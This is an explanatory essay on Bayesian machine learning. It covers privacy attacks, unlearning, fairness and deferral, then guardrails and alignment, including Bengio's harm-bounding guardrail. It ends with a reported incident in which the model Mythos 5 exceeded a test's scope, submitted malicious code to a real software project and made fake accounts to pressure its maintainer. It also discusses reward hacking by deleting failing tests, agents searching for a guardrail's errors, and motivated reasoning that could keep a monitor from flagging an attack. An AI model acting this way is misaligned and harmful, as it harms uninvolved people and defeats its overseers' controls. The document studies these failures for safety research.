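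The Bayesian attack's advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where it identified 13.59% of members, compared with 13.54% for the best rival with eight models. It was also smaller on CIFAR-100 when every attacker could train 64 reference models. A version of the Bayesian attack then identified 45.57% of members and LiRA 43.33%. The main benefit is less computation, which lets more people run strong attacks. The percentages may be lower for models trained on a full dataset, because the target models were trained on only a fifth of each one and models with less data usually overfit more.

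Lassila and colleagues' attack uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that a record was in a model's training data. It starts with a prior probability and updates it by comparing the target model's loss on the record with the losses of reference models. The attack matched or beat LiRA and another leading attack with much less computation.

Neither paper shows that Bayesian networks leak more, because in both the attacker uses the Bayesian methods. Defenders can also run these attacks to check a privacy claim. If an attack identifies 35.75% of members with a 1% false positive rate, the training procedure has a privacy loss of at least about 3.6, ignoring δ. If a model is trained with differential privacy, the limit on its privacy loss also holds against Bayesian attackers.

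### Deleting records and sharing posteriors

Bayes' theorem also suggests a way to remove one person's data without retraining. If x is the record to delete, and the model treats records as independent given the weights, dividing the posterior by that record's likelihood undoes its effect:

p(θ | D without x) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(x | θ)

In the example with three weight settings, dividing by the surprising label's likelihoods and rescaling takes the posterior probabilities from 0.08, 0.37 and 0.55 back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In a deep network, this division can remove a person's influence only from the weights that the posterior covers. A last-layer method would leave the person's influence on the earlier layers, and a Bayesian adapter would leave any influence on the pretrained weights. Someone could use membership inference to check whether any influence remains.

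Federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the data, could use a similar calculation. Each hospital would send a posterior based on its own patients, and a coordinator would multiply the posteriors and correct for counting the prior more than once. The records would stay in the hospitals, but that alone doesn't give differential privacy. The mean and variances of a Gaussian posterior depend on the records, so sending them without added noise can still reveal whether a particular patient was included.

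## Fairness and accountability

Supporters of Bayesian methods claim that priors can make models fairer, that deferring uncertain cases to a human protects people for whom a model's predictions are unreliable, that stating uncertainty makes decisions more transparent, and that reusable models would spread power more widely. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Priors that favour fair models

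Papamarkou and colleagues cite work by Tim Rudner, one of their co-authors, to support the idea that a prior can favour fairness. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a common failure, in which a network does well on average by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold for a small group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1% of the pictures show blond men. An ordinary network trained to recognise blond hair was right 95% of the time on average, but only 47% of the time for the group it did worst on.

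One proposed prior makes a weight setting more probable if the network works for every group. It requires a small set of examples with group labels, in which examples from rare groups count for more. If c(θ) is the network's average loss on this reweighted set, the prior multiplies the usual Gaussian by e^(−λc(θ)), where λ sets the strength of the preference. Suppose two weight settings fit the training data equally well, but have losses of 0.2 and 0.7 on the reweighted set. With λ = 10, this factor favours the first setting by e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

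A low loss on a handful of examples could be luck. Rudner and colleagues therefore compute c(θ) after shifting the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the prior favours weights whose loss stays low after a small change.

The method was tested on CelebA and two other datasets, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds, usually against matching backgrounds, so networks learn to rely on the background. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and networks learn to rely on words such as "never". The method could use group labels for between a tenth and a fifth of the examples. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group.

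| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Group-aware prior, last layer | 93.2% | 90.2% | 74.3% |
| Group-aware prior, all layers | 93.8% | 90.2% | 77.8% |

The group-aware prior slightly outperformed two non-Bayesian methods, last-layer retraining and group DRO, but it lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.3% to 91.5%. Last-layer retraining trains a network as usual, then retrains its last layer on data in which every group is equally common. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group and needs group labels for the whole training set. Another non-Bayesian method, which estimates the missing group labels, reached 89.8% on CelebA.

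These results provide little evidence about Bayesian averaging, because Rudner and colleagues used only the single most probable weight setting. In that form, as they point out, the prior amounts to an extra penalty in ordinary training. The prior is a convenient way to express a preference for fair models, but a developer could add the same penalty without calling it a prior. The results also depend heavily on the shift in the weights, which they took from a non-Bayesian training method. Without it, the last-layer version's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 90.2% to 83.2%, below that of last-layer retraining.

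### Choosing the criterion and the groups

Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which fairness criterion a model should meet, so someone still has to choose one. Besides worst-group accuracy, the options include statistical parity, which requires a model to approve the same share of each group, and equal opportunity, which requires it to approve the same share of qualified applicants in each group. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model would approve exactly those 140 people, which would satisfy equal opportunity but miss statistical parity by 20 percentage points.

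Someone must also define the groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes used to define them, which leaves most groups with few members. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. If a model is right 90% of the time for a group, its accuracy measured on 20 members has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points, so an apparent disparity may be noise.

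*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes hierarchical Bayesian models, which stabilise the estimate for each small group by using data from the others. Suppose a model is right for 14 of 20 people in one group and for 90% of people overall. A prior worth 20 observations at 90% would raise the group's estimated accuracy from 70% to 80%. This reduces false alarms but can hide a real disparity. The method measures fairness and doesn't need a Bayesian neural network.

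Averaging over networks can make outcomes less equal. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared ensembles of ten networks with their individual members on 15 tasks using faces and chest X-rays. The ensembles always performed better. When networks classified people as young or old, ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but widened the statistical parity gap between men and women by the same amount. On some other tasks, the gaps shrank or barely changed.

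The cause seems to be that an ensemble's members disagree more about some groups than others, and averaging their predictions helps only where they disagree. To check this, Schweighofer and colleagues built a dataset in which each input for one group combined two different pictures of the same type of garment, while each input for the other group repeated one picture. The members disagreed more about the first group, and only that group benefited from averaging.

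Setting a separate decision threshold for each group removed the added unfairness without reducing accuracy. This worked better for ensembles than for single networks because the ensembles' probabilities were better calibrated, which is a point in favour of averaging. But the system has to know each person's group when it makes the decision.

### Who benefits from deferral

The deferral rule, which passes uncertain cases to a human, can widen accuracy gaps between groups, even though it should help groups that the model handles poorly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found on five datasets that deferring more cases always raised average accuracy on the rest. On CelebA, however, accuracy for the worst-off group fell. On MultiNLI, deferring half of all cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while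 the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

Average accuracy can rise while one group's accuracy falls. Suppose, for example, that a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and defers the cases it is least sure about.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct with no deferral | 810 (90%) | 46 (46%) | 856 (85.6%) |
| Cases the model still decides | 600 | 60 | 660 |
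| Correct among those | 588 (98%) | 24 (40%) | 612 (92.7%) |

Group B's accuracy falls because the model is right about 22 of its 40 uncertain cases but only 24 of its 60 confident ones. This happens when a network relies on a misleading pattern. For example, a network that has learned that men are rarely blond will be confidently wrong about many blond men.

Jones and colleagues proved a more general version. They score each prediction by the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Deferral removes the scores closest to zero. If a group's scores follow a bell curve, deferral raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring all scores between −1 and 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. With a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, it lowers accuracy from 31% to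 18%.

Jones and colleagues also measured confidence with dropout, a form of approximate Bayesian inference, but this didn't solve the problem. The trends were similar and slightly worse. Training with group DRO, which makes accuracy more equal across groups before any deferral, largely did solve it. A group-aware prior might help in the same way, but Rudner and colleagues did not test it with deferral.

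Whether deferral helps group B depends heavily on the doctors who review the deferred cases, as well as on accuracy in the remaining cases. If the doctors are always right, total errors in the example fall from 90 to 12 in group A and from 54 to 36 in group B. Both groups are better off, but the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's rises from about five to 27.

Human reviewers aren't always reliable. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) cites research by Angelova and others, which found that most human overrides of a model's recommendation either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A few people did better than the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

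### Whether uncertainty is equally good for every group

A model that is less accurate for one group can still be safe if it is also less certain about that group. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) found this pattern in skin lesion classifiers that used ensembles with dropout. As they removed the uncertain cases, accuracy rose for patients both under and over 60, and the gap between the two groups narrowed.

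Attempts to make the model fairer could worsen its uncertainty estimates. When Mehta and colleagues trained on equal numbers of images from each age group, the accuracy gap between groups was smaller at first but widened as they removed uncertain cases. Overall accuracy also fell. Group DRO, which had worked well for Jones and colleagues, still left gaps for some types of lesion. Equal accuracy before uncertain cases are removed therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy afterwards.

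The choice of uncertainty measure also matters for fairness. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021) compared several measures on breast scans. The measures' effects differed between racial groups and between scanner types, even when overall performance looked similar.

Recent studies have compared how often models are uncertain about different groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how school pupils will answer questions, with a target of deferring 20% of cases. Deferral rates were nearly equal for boys, girls and pupils of unspecified gender, at 19% to 22%, but were 15% to 18% for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper does not classify this difference as unfair, because it found no group whose cases were deferred more often than their difficulty would suggest.

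*Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a Bayesian model of patient data had gaps in uncertainty of 15.3% between types of medical facility, 6.8% by socioeconomic status, 3.9% by age and 0.5% by sex. Uncertainty was higher where health records were of lower quality. These gaps may correctly reflect poor data, in which case making the model equally confident about everyone would hide the problem. But if a single uncertainty threshold triggers human review, patients with poor records would still wait for review more often.

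Withholding predictions when a model is uncertain could be illegal. Sargeant and colleagues analyse the practice under Britain's Equality Act 2010, using loans and criminal sentencing as examples. A threshold on uncertainty applies to everyone, but it may put some groups at a disadvantage by sending their applications through a slower and less consistent process. If it does, it is unlawful indirect discrimination unless the organisation can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The organisation would have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the model, use separate thresholds, or show the prediction with a warning.

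Sargeant and colleagues think a warning is legally safer, but aren't sure it leads to better decisions. A lender might see that the model is unsure about a favourable prediction and refuse the loan out of caution or prejudice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could also deliberately use uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people they would rather not serve.

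### Uncertainty as transparency

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) argues that organisations should tell people how uncertain a model is, as well as explaining its predictions. An explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that a short credit history counted against them, but not that the training data included few similar applicants and the model estimated only a 55% chance that its prediction was right. An applicant who knew this would have a stronger case for asking a person to reconsider the decision.

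Uncertainty can also reveal groups that are under-represented in the training data, as in the position paper's loan example. It is much less useful for finding prejudice in the labels. If managers at a company have consistently underrated women, a model trained on their ratings will learn to underrate women too, and more such ratings will make the model more certain of its predictions.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that giving a range instead of a single number generally doesn't destroy trust, though this is a common worry. Very wide ranges may be an exception, since people trusted scientists less after reading COVID-19 death projections with large ranges. This evidence comes from public statistics, not AI predictions about individuals. If it also applies to those predictions, disclosing uncertainty could reduce trust most for people from under-represented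 groups, whose ranges are likely to be widest.

People can also trust an uncertainty estimate without understanding it. Sargeant, Bhatt and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to interpret uncertainty and sometimes made worse decisions because of it. Other studies found that people often followed a model's recommendation even when it was wrong, and that adding an explanation made them more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct.

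The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried something similar in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but required five written warnings with each report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and the score still influences them. The warnings were about the tool in general, so a warning about an individual prediction might work better, but these doubts are a reason to test disclosures before relying on them.

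Transparency can also conflict with privacy, because detailed uncertainty estimates may help a membership inference attack.

### Resources and monopoly

In a talk abstract published by Fortuin and colleagues, Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, argues that modern AI's biggest challenge is the huge resources it requires, because they favour monopoly and harm society in the long run. Khan proposes to "retrain less and reuse more", with models that keep learning as new data arrive. Khan thinks Bayesian principles work best in this setting.

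The abstract gives no data on costs or competition. The argument holds only if Bayesian updating works well in large models, requires much less computation than retraining, and produces savings that reach people outside the largest companies. There is some evidence for the first condition, since Bayesian updating reduced forgetting when a language model learned from one book after another, but that experiment involved only a small adapter.

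Whether the savings would weaken a monopoly depends on who has access to the original model. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computation, and its owner retrains it from scratch in each of the next five years, for a total of 600. If the owner could instead update the model each year with 5 units, the total would fall to 125. A competitor without a model would still need 100 units to train one, so the savings would mostly help the owner. If the owner shared the weights, the competitor could make the same five updates with 25 units.

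Sharing weights matters at least as much as Bayesian updating, and developers can already adapt shared models with ordinary fine-tuning. Bayesian updating could still help if it reduced forgetting or needed less data than fine-tuning. But averaging over many weight settings for each prediction would add computation, which would favour the companies with the most processors.

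## Bayesian uncertainty and the risks of advanced AI

The evidence so far is mostly about models that classify images or answer questions, but many worries about advanced AI concern agents, systems that choose and carry out actions to achieve a goal. An agent can misjudge a situation, as a classifier can, but it can also judge the situation correctly and pursue the wrong goal.

Optimists expect Bayesian methods to help agents handle unfamiliar situations and learn what people want. An agent that recognised an unfamiliar situation could stop or ask for help. People won't correct an agent forever, so it has to learn their preferences from few examples, and priors and uncertainty estimates should matter most when data is scarce. Some researchers also see Bayesian work as a hedge in case ordinary deep learning never copes well with unfamiliar situations.

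### Uncertainty about the goal

A reward function scores outcomes, and an agent tries to get a high score. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. Reward function A counts passing tests, while B measures whether the program works. The agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4.

| Action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the bug | 8 | 8 | 8 |
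| Delete the failing tests | 10 | −20 | −2 |

An agent that keeps only the most probable reward function deletes the tests, while one that averages over both reward functions fixes the bug. The second agent also has a reason to ask the user first. If it knew which function was right, it could expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points, compared with 8 for fixing the bug without asking, so an answer is worth up to 1.2 points.

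Averaging isn't always cautious, though. If the probability of A rises to 0.95, deleting the tests has the highest average reward, 8.5. An agent that judged each action by its worst plausible reward would still fix the bug. Neither rule helps if B is missing from the agent's list.

A similar problem arises in training language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. With enough optimisation, the language model learns to produce answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, a problem called over-optimisation.

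*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Each answer was scored by the lowest score in the ensemble, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using these scores to choose the best of many generated answers nearly eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. With reinforcement learning, preventing over-optimisation also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) applied the Laplace approximation to a reward model's adapter and also reduced over-optimisation when choosing among sampled answers.

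In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the earlier point that a Bayesian adapter leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

### A bound on harm

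Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. They compare theories about the world to members of a committee, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safer, because the highest estimate can't be below the right one. But a large committee will nearly always have an alarmist, so the guardrail ignores theories that have become too improbable. It works as follows:

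1. Give every theory a prior probability and update it on the data with Bayes' theorem.
2. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Compute the probability of harm from the proposed action under each remaining theory, and take the highest.
4. Refuse the action if that figure is above a threshold C.

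Suppose that three theories started out equally probable and now have the posterior probabilities below.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Kept if α = 0.1 | Kept if α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 60% | No | Yes |

The average probability of harm is 4.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action if C were 10%. With α = 0.1, the highest remaining estimate is 2%, and the guardrail also allows the action. With α = 0.01, theory 3 remains and the guardrail blocks the action.

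If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory and so never underestimates harm. In the example, the prior is one third, so a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05) requires α to be below about 0.017, which rules out 0.1 but allows 0.01.

The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true theory don't count against it on average. Specifically, one divided by the theory's posterior probability never rises in expectation. A positive quantity with that property has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value. If α is below that level, step 2 therefore always keeps the true theory with at least 95% probability. The bound holds even when each observation depends on earlier ones, as happens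 when an agent's actions affect what it sees.

For independent observations, a simpler rule is to pick the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. In the example, that is theory 3. This rule also gives a safe upper limit after enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

### What the bound assumes

The true theory must be among the candidate theories and have a prior probability above zero. Someone must also be able to compute the posterior, and each theory must give a probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues don't require developers to write a complete safety rule, but they leave open how to produce data informative about harm.

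The guarantee also gets harder to use as the list of theories grows. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. The guardrail then has to account for very improbable theories, and one of them will often predict harm.

Bengio and colleagues saw this in a small simulated game where rewards are also uncertain. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible lists. If a single reward is too high, the game "explodes" and ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps with each guardrail.

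With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Averaging prevented all explosions when C was low enough. In this test, the more cautious guardrail had no clear advantage over one that used the ordinary predictive distribution.

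Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when C was 10%. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. To keep a long task safe, the limit on each action must therefore be much stricter than the risk people would accept for the whole task.

The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The true theory might predict when harm happens, and a rival theory when the system records it. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, however much data there is. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeded, the false record would count as evidence against the true theory.

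The bound cannot yet be used in practice, because nobody has an efficient way to compute the posterior over rich theories of the world or to search those theories for the most alarming plausible one. A neural network would probably have to estimate both, and an agent might learn to exploit its errors. Feng and colleagues' attacks on Bayesian image classifiers show how serious this could be, since the altered images both fooled the networks and made them more confident.

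### A predictor without goals

A guardrail is of little use if the system that estimates harm has its own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio also co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present a formal argument that such a system would be safe. The system's core is a predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language.

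The training data would keep claims separate from facts. If someone writes on a website that a bridge is unsafe, the predictor learns that the claim appeared there on a certain date, and estimates separately whether the bridge is unsafe. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals and biases of the people whose writing it learns from.

Training must also ignore the effects of the predictions. A forecast of a bank run can help cause one, so a system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true might learn to cause bank runs. The Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed dataset, so it would not be rewarded for causing the events it predicts.

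Separate software would decide whether to release each prediction by comparing the odds of harm if the prediction is released with the odds if it is withheld. For example, if the probability of harm is 1% without the prediction and 5% with it, releasing it raises the natural logarithm of the odds by about 1.65. Software with a limit of 1 on this increase would withhold the prediction.

According to the main theorem, training is unlikely, under stated assumptions, to produce a predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. Serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't reward that coordination. In a simplified example, if a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a 10% probability, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But if one shared flaw could cause them all, the chance could be as high as 10%.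 The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous patterns are rare and that training doesn't favour them by accident.

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also measure safety by the posterior, not by the truth, so even a perfect predictor could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Much of the protection comes from how the system is trained, not from Bayesian averaging. Uncertainty estimates make the predictor cautious, but the treatment of claims and the absence of rewards for consequences should keep it from developing goals.

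By mid-2026 the Scientist AI was still mainly a design. The safety paper lists requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads to develop the system. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to test the safety paper's assumptions. In July, LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

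### Why some researchers are sceptical

Some AI safety researchers who trained in Bayesian machine learning doubt that Bayesian methods will matter much for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as intended. These methods have tended to lag years behind the leading models, partly because of the computation they require. If the newest systems are always the most dangerous, a method that arrives years later would protect people only from older, less dangerous ones.

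Another objection is that advanced systems will probably combine many networks and tools, and making each part Bayesian doesn't make the whole system Bayesian. Suppose a calibrated guardrail misses one in every 1,000 harmful plans. An agent that keeps proposing different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting one through within 1,000 attempts. The guardrail's error rate on randomly chosen plans is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is when an agent is searching for its mistakes.

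The objection I find hardest to answer is that deception and misaligned goals aren't errors of calibration.

 A deceptive system could have perfectly calibrated beliefs, including about which lies people will believe. Better uncertainty estimates might even make it more effective.

Defenders reply that researchers usually test Bayesian methods where they are least needed, on large fixed datasets that require no decisions. The methods should matter more when data are scarce, new evidence keeps arriving and a system has to act on it. Some defenders concede that current approximations don't work very well, but argue that the field should pursue several approaches because nobody knows which will succeed. These replies address the complaint about performance better than the one about goals.

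A few years ago, clear alignment failures were too rare to test such arguments on. That has changed.

### A model that attacked a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

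Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of its earlier progress. They inserted into this summary up to 16 pieces of information that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

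After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

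Better calibration could have helped with one part of this. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such assistants too. If the file is equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated, Bayes' theorem leaves a 50% belief at 50%. A model that treats the file as five times more likely in a simulation would raise that belief to 83%, and misreading two more clues in the same way would raise it to 99%.

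A cautious decision rule could also have stopped the attack without settling whether the maintainer was real. Even a justified 90% belief that the maintainer was simulated leaves a 10% chance of attacking a real person. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would calculate that harm was very likely under the plausible theory that the maintainer was real, and block the attack. This case favours their proposal, provided that the guardrail counts such an attack as harm and makes its own estimate.

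That independence matters because a model's invalid reasoning can seem to justify its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in a separate incident, this would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging what Mythos 5 did. Asking the model whether the attack was harmful would have blocked many of the replayed attacks, but it would probably have failed in the original situation, where the model lacked the added information and usually didn't give the right answer.

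With all 16 additions, the model could already answer correctly, so calibration could not have made its actions match its answers. A calibration test made up of direct questions might even have been reassuring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and other incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Bayesian methods might reduce the motivated reasoning, but only if they correct the model's beliefs while it is working on the task. The willingness to do harm is a problem with the model's goals rather than its beliefs.

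Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that its tools' results were fabricated, and newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were in an alignment test. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the main explanation in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm the attack would do.
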